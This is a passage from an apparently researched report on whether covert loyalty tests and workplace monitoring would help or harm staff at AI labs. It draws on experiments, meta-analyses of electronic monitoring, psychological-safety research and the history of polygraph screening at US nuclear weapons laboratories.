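Belot and Schröder found no sign that monitoring students' accuracy affected theft, since the same number stole in each group. But with about 30 students per group, they could easily have missed a rise in the theft rate from 10 to 20 per cent. This is a serious gap for AI labs, because theft is closer than lateness to the misconduct they fear. A tenth of the students stole, and the sum involved was €1.53. It is far from clear that someone who pockets a collectable coin would also sell an employer's secrets,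 so dismissing everyone who stole could remove people who pose no such risk.

A more recent laboratory experiment tested for similar side effects in lying. Participants reported their own payoffs from two tasks at the same time. The experimenters varied how strictly they monitored and punished lies about one task, and never punished lies about the other. As monitoring of the first task became stricter, participants lied less about it but more about the second.

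Much of a lab's security depends on behaviour that nobody checks closely, such as whether people question an unfamiliar visitor or admit to sending a file to the wrong address. If a company tests only how employees respond to bribes, they may handle bribes better but behave worse elsewhere, and the company probably wouldn't notice the decline.

### Monitoring people with real jobs

The strongest evidence that monitoring works in a real workplace comes from a telemarketing company in the United States, whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how closely the company monitored these employees. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* gives the number of employees as 768, more than eight times as many as Belot and Schröder hired.

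The researchers wanted to know how many employees were "rational cheaters", people who break the rules whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction took advantage when monitoring became laxer, while a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes. Monitoring therefore restrained some people who would otherwise have cheated but had little effect on the rest. The company could not easily tell the two groups apart in advance, so it had to monitor everybody. MIT Sloan Management Review describes this as a dilemma, because the monitoring that weeds out cheats may also harm other employees' morale and motivation.

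This supports deterrence better than the indirect evidence on polygraphs does, because the researchers changed the monitoring themselves and observed real employees. But callers can cheat many times a week for small gains, and learn from experience how likely the company is to catch them. An engineer may receive one serious offer in a career and has no comparable experience. The call-centre results therefore apply more directly to routine audits, such as checks on who has copied files, than to staged bribes. Like the telemarketing company's monitoring, these audits examine work that employees have already done.

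Across two studies, Thiel and colleagues found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. In one study, employees reported on their own conduct at work. In the other, the researchers told some participants that they were under surveillance and then gave people an opportunity to cheat.

A survey alone cannot show that monitoring caused the misconduct. Employers may monitor more closely where staff already steal, and badly run workplaces may both monitor people more and give them more reason to misbehave. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, although cheating on a researcher's test carries far less risk than cheating an employer.

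Nagin's and Thiel's teams may both be right. A caller whom the company is likely to catch has a direct reason to stop making false claims. Someone who knows only that a camera is running may feel less responsible without believing anybody will act on what it records. This suggests that vague surveillance, in which staff know the company is watching but not what it will do, is likely to bring the least benefit for the resentment it causes. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

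Fair treatment appears to soften the effect. In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) found that monitored employees were less likely to lose their sense of agency, meaning the sense that they are in charge of what they do, if they felt that their employer treated them fairly. The paper relates this to "overall justice", or how fairly an employer treats people in general. A company with a good reputation among its staff may therefore be able to monitor them with less harm. Covert tests could damage that reputation, though, since many people would regard being lied to by their employer as unfair.

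*Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary by the business ethics non-profit Ethical Systems, describes 2017 work by Holt, Lang and Sutton. Prospective employees thought a company less ethical, and were less likely to accept a job there, when they read that it monitored its staff heavily. Giving them the most common justifications for heavy monitoring did not improve their opinion of the company's ethics.

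The people in that research were judging a company from a description. Applicants to a frontier AI developer may find the reasons for strict security more convincing than the usual ones, because they know that governments want what the company has. Still, mentioning foreign intelligence services in the staff handbook is unlikely to remove every objection to covert tests. The experiments on shared and agreed limits suggest that it would be more promising to give staff some say in the rules and make managers follow them too.

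### What nobody has tested

Participants in the minimum-effort game and the coin task knew about the control in advance, so their reactions help predict how staff would respond to an announced programme. Those reactions are a much poorer guide to how an engineer would react on finding out that a friendly investor she met twice was working for her own security team. She learns that the company distrusted her and lied to her, and she may start to wonder about other people she has met through work.

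That reaction could be stronger than any in these experiments or, for some people, weaker. An engineer who refused the bribe and reported it might be proud of having passed, whereas the students with the coins had no chance to prove themselves. An engineer who kept quiet about the meetings might feel humiliated. Nobody in the experiments could resign, warn colleagues about the employer or decide against reporting a safety problem, so the researchers could not observe the reactions that would matter most to a lab.

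So little research exists partly because covert loyalty tests are hard to study experimentally. Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants, partly because they fear that people who have been deceived will not believe researchers in later experiments. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants, but they normally explain the deception soon afterwards, and the participants do not depend on them for a salary. To test staged bribes properly, a researcher would need an employer willing to deceive its staff and let an outsider measure the effects.

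Many employers already send their staff fake phishing messages, a milder kind of deception than a covert loyalty test. A company could randomly divide its staff into two groups and tell only one of them about such an exercise in advance. Afterwards, it could tell everyone about the exercise and compare how many people in each group reported a genuine problem over the following months. This would test the effect of advance notice, but not of an actor befriending someone and then offering money.

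Even this simple comparison needs a fairly large staff. Suppose 60 per cent of people who had advance notice would report the next problem they saw, but only 45 per cent of the others would. The company would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and every one of them would have to come across a problem worth reporting. The group with access to the weights would probably be too small, so the company would have to include other staff, who have less access to protect and may feel differently about being tested.

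## Surveys and pooled studies of monitored workers

Research on electronic monitoring is closer to ordinary working life than most of the experiments on control, because employers have watched their staff through computers, cameras and location trackers for decades. Single studies of these employees are often small and contradict one another, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to larger studies. Several teams have done this for electronic monitoring, including two that published large analyses in 2022. Neither analysis included staged bribes, but both measured reactions that would also concern a company after a covert test.

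### How monitored workers differ from others

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples of workers and students from studies dating from 1986 to 2022. Besides satisfaction, stress and performance, it covered counterproductive work behaviour, which means deliberately breaking an employer's rules or working against its interests, for example by wasting company resources or humiliating colleagues.

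Each result is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.10. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce and someone picked one monitored and one unmonitored worker at random, the monitored worker would be the more satisfied of the two in about 44 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The last column of the table makes the same conversion for each outcome, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

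| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95 per cent interval | Pairs in which the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44 in 100 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56 in 100 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49 in 100 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55 in 100 |

The interval is the range of average correlations that fit the data reasonably well. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied, more stressed and more likely to misbehave, and they performed no better. Siegel and colleagues argue that small differences can still seriously harm people whose employers monitor them for hours a day over many years. That argument applies poorly to a covert test, which an employee may go through only once.

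The correlations also varied widely between studies. For counterproductive behaviour, the standard deviation of the true correlations was 0.16, which is larger than the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring goes with less misbehaviour in nearly three settings out of ten, so a company can't tell from the average whether monitoring goes with more or less misbehaviour in its own workplace.

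In the larger of the two 2022 meta-analyses, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and more stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

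An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people and found a correlation of 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) between monitoring and how well people did their assigned tasks. By the time the article was published, the sample had grown by a third and the team no longer claimed any gain. The final finding agrees with that of Siegel and colleagues, so the gain was probably small or limited to certain jobs.

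Few companies would run loyalty tests to make engineers more productive, so they should care more about contextual performance. This means the useful things people do beyond their assigned tasks, such as helping a colleague or, arguably, reporting an odd stranger. Across nine samples in the 2020 version, the correlation between monitoring and contextual performance was −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.11). Ordinary monitoring doesn't seem to make people noticeably less helpful, which is some reassurance for a security team.

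The link between monitoring and stress is less uniform than the summary suggests. In the 2020 version, the overall correlation was 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23). In the four samples on monitoring for administrative or safety reasons, it was 0.16, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.37, so those samples are compatible with no extra stress. No study in that version measured stress under monitoring meant to help staff improve.

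Hardly any of this research concerns people like AI researchers. Siegel and colleagues note that many studies used undergraduates or clerical workers and that most took place in call centres or laboratories. The average participant was under 29, and half of the studies dated from 2009 or earlier. One exception is a field experiment with airline captains, who cut their fuel use most when they had a target. Captains are highly skilled, but their fuel use is easier to measure than loyalty.

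### Openness, invasiveness and choice

The results on openness are the most relevant to covert loyalty tests, because those tests are kept secret. Ravid's team measured openness by how much employees knew about the monitoring, from nothing to its purpose, timing and extent. They counted monitoring as more invasive when it covered more of what people did, singled out individuals or left them less control. The 2020 version gives these correlations, with intervals in brackets.

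| Outcome | More open monitoring | More invasive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes overall | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39) | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) |
| Sense of fairness | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.41) | −0.16 (−0.29 to −0.02) |
| Job satisfaction | 0.38 (0.05 to 0.71) | −0.05 (−0.44 to 0.34) |
| Commitment to the employer | 0.29 (0.06 to 0.52) | −0.18 (−0.55 to 0.18) |
| Sense that privacy was invaded | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.03) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.32) |

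A correlation of 0.24 means that, in about 64 of 100 pairs of workers, the one who knows more about the monitoring has the better attitude. That is a bigger difference than the one between monitored and unmonitored workers, so how an employer monitors may affect attitudes more than whether it monitors. Openness about monitoring also went with a stronger feeling that the employer supported its staff (a correlation of 0.37, from 0.07 to 0.66). Openness might still worsen attitudes in some settings, since Ravid and colleagues estimated that its correlation with attitudes would be below −0.06 in one setting out of ten.

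Only two samples addressed whether openness about monitoring reduces stress, and only two addressed whether it helps people do their assigned tasks, which is too few to answer either question. Across five samples, openness had a correlation of 0.10 with performance broadly defined, but the interval, from −0.06 to 0.25, includes zero.

An announced programme of covert tests would fall somewhere in the middle of this scale. The company could tell staff that the tests exist, who approves them, and what happens to the results and to people who fail. It would have to withhold the date and the actor's identity for the test to work. The pooled studies don't show how much of the benefit of openness remains when an employer withholds the most important details.

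It is harder to tell how these findings apply to an unannounced programme, because staff might report being content until they learned of it. Neither the 2020 version nor Siegel and colleagues give a separate result for people who discovered secret monitoring, which would be the closest parallel to an engineer learning her investor friend's real identity.

Control over the monitoring mattered about as much as openness. Employees with some say over how and when they were monitored had better attitudes (0.24, from 0.12 to 0.36) and thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26, from 0.11 to 0.41). This fits the experiments in which a minimum that players had agreed on often did not reduce effort. People can't choose when they are covertly tested, but they could choose whether to take a job that exposes them to such tests, provided that refusing doesn't end their career.

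What the employer is trying to learn probably matters too. In a typology Ravid's team proposed earlier, monitoring is most invasive when it targets thoughts, feelings or bodily responses, less so when it targets a person's body or location, and least when it targets task performance. A yield test targets character, so it falls near the most invasive end, while a reporting test is closer to measuring performance. According to the 2020 version, there were few studies of the most invasive monitoring, so most of the pooled results come from milder kinds.

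The stated purpose also made some difference. Ravid's team grouped loss prevention, the category that best fits loyalty tests, with performance appraisal and profit. Monitoring for these purposes was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20, from −0.38 to −0.03). Monitoring for administration or safety had a correlation of 0.05 with attitudes (0.01 to 0.10), though only three samples measured it. A company could truthfully say that its tests protect staff from foreign recruiters, and employees would be more likely to believe this if the company trained people who failed instead of dismissing them.

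Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2017) advise employers to be open about monitoring, to restrict it to work-related behaviour, and to use it for learning and development rather than deterrence. A secret yield test in which an actor befriends an engineer over coffee goes against all three recommendations. But the pooled evidence for favouring development is thin. In the 2020 version, the correlation between developmental monitoring and attitudes was 0.20, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.61, and Siegel and colleagues had too few studies to test the effect of developmental monitoring on satisfaction or stress.

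One result mildly favours loyalty tests, because they are rare. Continuous monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.22, interval −0.43 to −0.01), while periodic monitoring, or recording for later viewing, showed no relationship on average (0.00, interval −0.25 to 0.25). However, the intervals overlap heavily, and Ravid and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of monitoring.

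### What a survey cannot show about cause

Most of the workplace studies are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured monitoring and its supposed effects at a single point in time. A correlation between the two may mean that monitoring makes people unhappy or, as with the survey by Thiel and colleagues, that employers monitor more closely where something was already wrong.

Siegel and colleagues point out that monitoring is easiest to introduce where work is simple and repetitive. Suppose monitoring has no effect on satisfaction, and 50 per cent of workers in routine jobs are satisfied, compared with 70 per cent of those in more varied jobs. If employers monitor 80 of 100 routine workers and 20 of 100 workers with varied jobs, 54 per cent of monitored workers would be satisfied, compared with 66 per cent of unmonitored workers.

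| Type of job | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40 of 80 satisfied | 10 of 20 satisfied |
| Varied | 14 of 20 satisfied | 56 of 80 satisfied |
| Both together | 54 of 100 satisfied | 66 of 100 satisfied |

Within each type of job, monitoring makes no difference. A survey that ignored the type of job would still find a correlation of about −0.12, slightly stronger than the −0.10 that Siegel and colleagues found. Good surveys adjust for such differences, but only for those the researchers thought to measure.

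Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides whom to monitor. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) in laboratories and 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) in workplaces. They concluded that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect, since the tasks are brief and usually have no consequences. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. Some of the extra stress in workplaces may also come from the kinds of job that employers choose to monitor, because nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments and all but three of the workplace studies were not.

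The evidence on satisfaction is more consistent. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.10 in laboratory studies and −0.13 in workplaces, which suggests that monitoring makes people somewhat less satisfied, although the laboratory samples were too small to rule out no effect (−0.23 to 0.04).

The same problem affects the comparison of monitoring with and without feedback. Monitoring that gave employees feedback went with much lower satisfaction (−0.31) than monitoring that did not (−0.10). But both samples with feedback came from workplaces, and all five without it came from laboratories, so the difference may have nothing to do with feedback. It is therefore weak evidence for withholding the news from people who pass a covert test.

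The link with counterproductive behaviour has the weakest evidence of the four. Only one of the studies behind it took place in a laboratory. At least one came from Thiel's team, so the pooled figure doesn't independently confirm their finding that monitored employees break more rules.

By a rough calculation, lower satisfaction and higher stress could explain less than half of the link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour. Siegel and colleagues took the usual correlations among these outcomes from a research database: −0.19 between counterproductive behaviour and satisfaction, 0.27 between counterproductive behaviour and stress, and −0.29 between satisfaction and stress. If monitoring led to counterproductive behaviour only by making people less satisfied and more stressed, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.04 between the two, compared with the 0.09 they found.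 The rest might come from employees who retaliate because they feel distrusted, as Frey would expect, or from employers who monitor troublesome workplaces. It could also be chance, since the interval around 0.09 extends down to 0.02.

In *Electronic performance monitoring*, Brinson and Amini (2024) report an online survey of 633 people about keyboard and camera monitoring. People who worried more about privacy tended to feel more reactance, the urge to resist limits on one's freedom, and those who felt more reactance tended to be less satisfied with their jobs. Trust in the employer was strongly linked to a favourable view of monitoring, more strongly than it was to lower reactance.

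A company can infer from its researchers' trust that covert tests would do little harm only if trust makes people accept monitoring. People may also trust their employer more because they have seen it monitor staff fairly, in which case covert tests could reduce the trust the company was relying on.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to measure trust before and after a company introduced tests, ideally in only some teams, or to assign people at random, as in the comparison of phishing drills with and without advance notice.

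### Leaving, staying and applying

Surveys of current staff miss people who have already left because of monitoring, and those who remain are likely to mind it less. A survey could therefore find little objection to monitoring at a company where the researchers who objected most had quit.

Neither Siegel and colleagues' work nor the 2020 version of Ravid's pooled results on turnover. The nearest outcome is commitment to the employer, which had a correlation of −0.10 with monitoring in the 2020 version. The interval runs from −0.37 to 0.18, which is compatible with either serious harm or a modest benefit. Ethical Systems cites Carlson (2017) and Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) for the view that turnover may rise with more monitoring. It adds that the link may be indirect, for example through lower job satisfaction or employees' reduced confidence in their own abilities.

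Whether the effect is direct or indirect could matter a lot to a company with a few people it can't replace. Suppose that 10 per cent of staff leave each year and that the company monitors half of all staff. If monitoring and leaving had a direct correlation of only 0.10, about 13 per cent of monitored staff would leave, nearly double the 7 per cent of other staff who would.

If monitoring affects departures only by lowering satisfaction, and satisfaction and leaving have a correlation of −0.20 (an illustrative figure), the correlation between monitoring and leaving would be only 0.02. About 10.6 per cent of monitored staff would leave, compared with 9.4 per cent of the others, a difference the company might never notice.

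Continuous monitoring plausibly affects retention by making a job slightly less pleasant. Discovering a covert test is a single event, and people sometimes resign over single events. Surveys of monitored workers therefore probably underestimate how many engineers would leave after finding out that a friend was an actor, though they can't show by how much.

Research by Holt, Lang and Sutton suggests that monitoring may also change who applies. People who still want the job after reading about loyalty tests may accept security rules more readily, which would help the company. They may also be less likely to object in general, which could be a drawback if the company relies on staff to question unsafe decisions.

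### Psychological safety and speaking up

The meta-analyses of monitoring provide little evidence on whether staff report problems, so this evidence has to come from research on psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) built on her earlier study of hospital teams. Nurses in some of those teams discussed medication errors openly, while nurses in others kept errors to themselves. A nurse in one of the less open teams told her that people "get put on trial" for mistakes.

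Edmondson then studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. She asked 427 team members questions such as whether mistakes were often held against people and whether it was safe to take a risk. She also measured "learning behaviour", such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Observers outside each team rated its behaviour and performance.

Teams that felt safer did more of these things. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the differences between teams in learning behaviour when team members rated both, and 35 per cent when the outside observers rated the behaviour. Some of the drop is probably because people who are happy with their team rate it highly on everything. Observers also miss some of what happens inside a team, so the true figure may lie in between. Many surveys of monitoring have the same weakness as the team members' ratings, because the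 same employees report both how closely their employer watches them and how they feel about their jobs.

Learning behaviour in turn predicted how well outside observers thought a team performed. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, psychological safety no longer predicted performance by itself. Feeling safe seems to help a team because people then ask questions and admit mistakes. An engineer who reports an embarrassing meeting with a stranger is doing something very similar.

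She also found that members of the same team gave similar answers, while teams within the company differed widely. This suggests that if a test humiliates an engineer, the five or six people she works with may become more guarded while the rest of the company carries on as before. An annual staff survey that reported only a company-wide average could easily miss this.

Teams tended to feel safer when their leaders coached them and the company gave them the support they needed. A team leader could therefore limit the damage after a test, but only if the company allowed the leader to talk about it. The damage would probably be worse if the leader had helped plan the test, for instance by telling the security team about the engineer's interests. Edmondson asked respondents whether anyone on their team would deliberately undermine their efforts, and an engineer who knew what her leader had done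 might well answer yes.

Later research broadly supports the link between psychological safety and useful behaviour at work. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. It tested whether safety predicts task performance and helpful behaviour beyond the job, even after allowing for good relations with leaders and engagement with work. According to the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, most of the expected links appeared, though many were moderate. The state put the chance that other explanations account for the results at 20 per cent, which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not a calculation from the data.

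Combining the two bodies of research gives a very rough estimate of how invasive monitoring might affect reporting. Invasive monitoring had a correlation of −0.17 with attitudes, and psychological safety had a correlation of about 0.6 with learning behaviour as rated by outside observers. If attitudes can stand in for psychological safety, learning behaviour can stand in for reporting, and monitoring affects reporting only through psychological safety, then the correlation between invasive monitoring and reporting would be about −0.10. In a company where half the staff were under invasive monitoring and 60 per cent of all staff would report a problem, about 55 per cent of the invasively monitored staff would report it, compared with 65 per cent of the others.

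Each of those assumptions could be wrong, and the 2020 version's finding on contextual performance suggests that ordinary monitoring could have almost no effect. A drop of ten percentage points would matter most for problems that only one person notices. If several colleagues see an engineer copying files at midnight, one of them will probably still speak up, but when a recruiter approaches someone privately, there is usually no other witness who could report it.

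## What loyalty screening did to US weapons laboratories

Scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, had information that a foreign state would pay for, unlike most of the people in the experiments and surveys. From 1999 the government required some staff at these laboratories to take polygraph tests to keep their access to secrets.

Many people predicted that staff would leave, and several official reviewers found very low morale. But counts of people who left, refused the test or stopped applying are much harder to find.

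### A spy scare and the first tests

In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, to restructure its counterintelligence and consider polygraph screening. Intelligence that surfaced that year suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen and computer scientist at Los Alamos.

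Los Alamos dismissed Lee on 8 March 1999. Shortly before, he had admitted to the FBI that he had failed to report a covert approach 11 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secrets, Science Are Volatile Mixture at Los Alamos Lab*. The government later held him in solitary confinement for nine months and charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but never with espionage. It eventually dropped all but one charge, CBS News reported in *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. Lee pleaded guilty to that charge, and the judge apologised to him, according to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's review of the suspected thefts.

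Anyone else at Los Alamos with an old, unreported contact could see that Lee had told the FBI about his and then lost his job, though the laboratory may have had other reasons for dismissing him. That gave them a reason to stay silent. A company that wants staff to report recruiters faces the same problem with people who would be reporting late, such as an engineer who has already met a recruiter twice.

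The Department of Energy began polygraph screening of staff in the same month that Los Alamos dismissed Lee. Examiners asked roughly 800 people in high-risk programmes whether they had been involved in espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information or unauthorised foreign contacts. Over the next seven years, the number of people the department tested or planned to test rose steeply and then fell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

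| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department proposes adding contractors with access to its most sensitive information | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory and extends it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
| April 2003 | Department proposes keeping the existing rules | More than 20,000 |
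| September 2003 | Department proposes narrower rules | About 4,500, plus random tests among 6,000 others |
| 2006 | Department adopts its final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Richardson lowered his figure from 3,000 after some laboratory staff protested. He said he would ask Congress to change the law, but in 2000 Congress expanded the programme again to include people with access to certain intelligence material.

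The department said it expected polygraph tests to deter leaks and give early warning of those that happened. It said the tests could also speed up temporary clearances and let employees under suspicion settle the matter quickly. By law, it could not punish somebody for a bad result alone unless it had first made reasonable efforts to check the answers by other means.

### What the laboratories predicted

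The department published its proposed rule in August 1999 and finalised it the following January, which gave staff time to object. That August, the director of Los Alamos told employees that he expected "a very strong impact" on the laboratory's ability to keep and attract people. A few weeks later he admitted that if thousands of people refused the test, he could not find unclassified jobs for all of them. Several employees had already said they would refuse.

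Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, brought these warnings to a public hearing in Washington. In *Statement of Steven Aftergood on the proposed DOE Polygraph Examination Regulation*, Aftergood (1999) argued that if enough scientists left, even over unjustified fears, the department would have weakened US weapons science in a way no foreign spy had.

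Aftergood also doubted that polygraphs deterred leaks, since the head of the CIA had complained that leaks were growing even though intelligence agencies tested all their staff. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many leaks there would have been without the tests, and people who talk to journalists may be unlike people who sell secrets. His objection that the proposed rule gave nobody the job of monitoring the programme was stronger. He asked who would raise the alarm if the programme began to drive staff away. If nobody at the department had that job, it is less surprising that good figures on departures are scarce.

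In *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia argued against polygraph screening. They expected some people to fail the test wrongly and others to refuse it on principle, which would gradually lower the quality of the technical staff. In the short term, they expected morale and commitment to fall because the tests would create distrust between employer and employee. They considered commitment an important protection against spies, so they thought screening could reduce security even if nobody resigned. Sandia employees had raised similar concerns about morale, recruitment and retention in a survey.

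The Sandia group accepted that the laboratories needed to check people. They wanted more thorough background investigations, more staff with the highest clearance, tighter limits on who could see what, and training to help colleagues recognise warning signs such as unexplained wealth. They also listed increased surveillance, stricter physical and computer security, and "sting operations" as alternatives that might be considered. They mentioned stings only in passing and did not say whether the targets would be suspects or staff picked at random. They added that any alternative would need an intellectual basis that the laboratories' scientists could accept.

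The scientists' reasons for objecting to the polygraph matter for covert loyalty tests. If they mainly thought it was bad science, they might have accepted a better test, even a staged one, but if they mainly resented being suspected, a staged bribe would have been worse. Both motives seem to have been present. A panel that reviewed the laboratories for the House intelligence committee in 2000 described attitudes to the polygraph as "very negative" and found that they ranged from the cautious and rational to the emotional and irrational. The panel considered the polygraph essential to counterintelligence and thought scientists were especially hard to persuade because they were used to precise and reliable techniques.

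The predictions are weak evidence about retention. The director would have had to run the programme and find other work for those who refused, so he had reason to stress the difficulties. Scientists who threatened to refuse or resign had not yet had to choose between the test and their work. Their warnings do show that opposition was widespread and began before most of them had been tested.

### Morale and silence at Los Alamos

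In May 2000, staff on Los Alamos's nuclear emergency team noticed that two computer drives containing sensitive weapons data were missing from a vault. Laboratory rules required them to report the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear of it until 1 June. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on 16 June. The Energy Secretary asked former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton to review what had gone wrong. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they could not establish what had happened to the drives, but they described a workforce that had become afraid of its own security system.

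Baker and Hamilton concluded that morale and productivity had been "devastated" by the Lee affair, a recent fire at the laboratory and the investigation of the drives. Employees described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices, and colleagues who had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton also recorded strong opposition to the polygraph on philosophical and scientific grounds, but said it was beyond their remit to judge whether its benefits outweighed the loss of scientists. Their findings describe the whole security crackdown, so nobody can tell from them how much of the damage came from the polygraph.

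Fear made some employees less willing to report security problems. One told Baker and Hamilton that reports of security violations had shot up a few years earlier, when the department encouraged them, but that officials had then started "coming after us". Another had been inclined to work with the security office a year before but was now too scared to talk to anybody. Baker and Hamilton warned that nobody would volunteer information about security lapses once employees feared prison for a mistake. They recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that people could report incidents without undue punishment.

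Fear does not fully explain the three-week delay in reporting the missing drives. Some staff argued that the drives did not count as missing until 30 May, because until then they might have been at another laboratory for an exercise, but managers rejected this explanation. Baker and Hamilton also blamed confused lines of authority, which led several offices to believe that someone else was responsible for security. The employees' comments came from two discussion sessions on a single day, mostly with people close to the investigation, who were probably more frightened than the rest of the laboratory.

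*Science and Security at Risk*, John Hamre's article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the work of a 19-member commission he chaired. The commission examined all the Department of Energy's laboratories, including those that did little or no classified work, and reported in May 2002 that trust between scientists and security staff had collapsed. Security staff thought scientists did not understand the threat and needed detailed rules, while scientists thought security staff cared more about showing compliance than about protecting secrets. Hamre wrote that new security measures had contributed to falling morale, especially at the three weapons laboratories, where the crackdown was harshest and the reforms seemed most arbitrary.

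Earlier loyalty programmes had raised the same concern about what people would be willing to say. After the Second World War, the government set up its personnel security system partly to carry out President Truman's and later Eisenhower's investigations of federal officials' loyalty, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*. In 1952 the social psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook published an interview study of how federal loyalty programmes affected what employees dared to say and do. A count of resignations would miss employees who stayed but decided to keep quiet.

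### The government's defence and retreat

In October 2002 the National Research Council released its critical review of polygraph screening. The Department of Energy first responded in April 2003 by proposing to keep its programme as it was. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism, but he also asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to review the policy. McSlarrow changed his mind during the review and explained why to senators on 4 September 2003. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003) contains his testimony and the critics' replies.

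McSlarrow, who had taken a polygraph test himself, argued that the laboratories were unusual targets. A spy could find the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons secrets there, along with secrets about other weapons of mass destruction and nuclear material. He therefore thought the department should adopt even a modest extra deterrent unless the objections were overwhelming.

McSlarrow also cited results from federal agencies that used similar tests. These agencies had caught job applicants whom foreign governments had sent to infiltrate them. Existing employees had admitted to passing on classified information, hiding contacts with foreign intelligence officers and seriously considering espionage. He said investigators who followed up these admissions had ended some relationships between employees and foreign officers and prevented others.

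He addressed the problem of false alarms by comparing a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. Investigators follow up a tip even though its source may be malicious or mistaken, but they do not punish anyone on the tip alone. He proposed that nobody should lose access to secrets solely because of a polygraph, and that a review board including the laboratory's director could consider unresolved cases. He pointed out that spies who passed the polygraph could also pass a background check, and that the department needed several methods because each would miss some people.

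McSlarrow proposed compulsory tests for about 4,500 people, which Government Executive's *Fewer employees at Energy Department to undergo lie-detector tests* described as a 78 per cent reduction. Roughly 6,000 others would face random tests, on the theory that unpredictable tests deter more people than scheduled ones. A company that announced random covert tests would rely on much the same logic. McSlarrow said the department would test as few of the 6,000 as it could, though he gave no percentage. If it tested 5 per cent (about 300 people) a year, each person would have about a 23 per cent chance of being tested at least once in five years.

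Critics at the hearing welcomed the cut but objected to the reasoning behind it. Senator Jeff Bingaman calculated that if the department still tested 5,000 people and the error rate in the council's example held, it would wrongly cast suspicion on 800 of them. McSlarrow said the department's actual rate of failed tests was far lower, but that he could discuss the figures only in a closed session. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the council's polygraph committee, thought the comparison with a tip was flawed because a tip about an employee would not normally set off a full investigation.

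Fienberg was also sceptical of the success stories. His committee had heard many accounts of spies and confessions but had never received written documentation that would let it assess them. McSlarrow attributed his examples to federal agencies in general and did not say that any came from the weapons laboratories. His examples show that some people confess when they face a polygraph, but not how many spies passed or how many admissions a good interview alone would have produced.

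Neither side had evidence on whether the polygraph deterred anyone. McSlarrow conceded that nobody knew and called his own view an impression. Fienberg said that opinions on his committee ranged from a real deterrent that nobody could measure to no deterrent at all, and that people rarely specified what the polygraph was supposed to deter. Bingaman suspected, after talking to staff, that it kept as many good scientists as spies out of the laboratories.

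The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, had already tried polygraph screening in the 1940s at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee. At one point more than 5,000 people were taking regular polygraph tests. Nine employees confessed to stealing material, but a closer investigation found that they had stolen nothing. A panel of scientists sympathetic to polygraphs still found major problems with the programme, and the commission ended it in 1953. Bingaman quoted the commission's finding that false alarms had harmed morale, recruitment and public relations. McSlarrow said he had not looked at the decision to end the programme.

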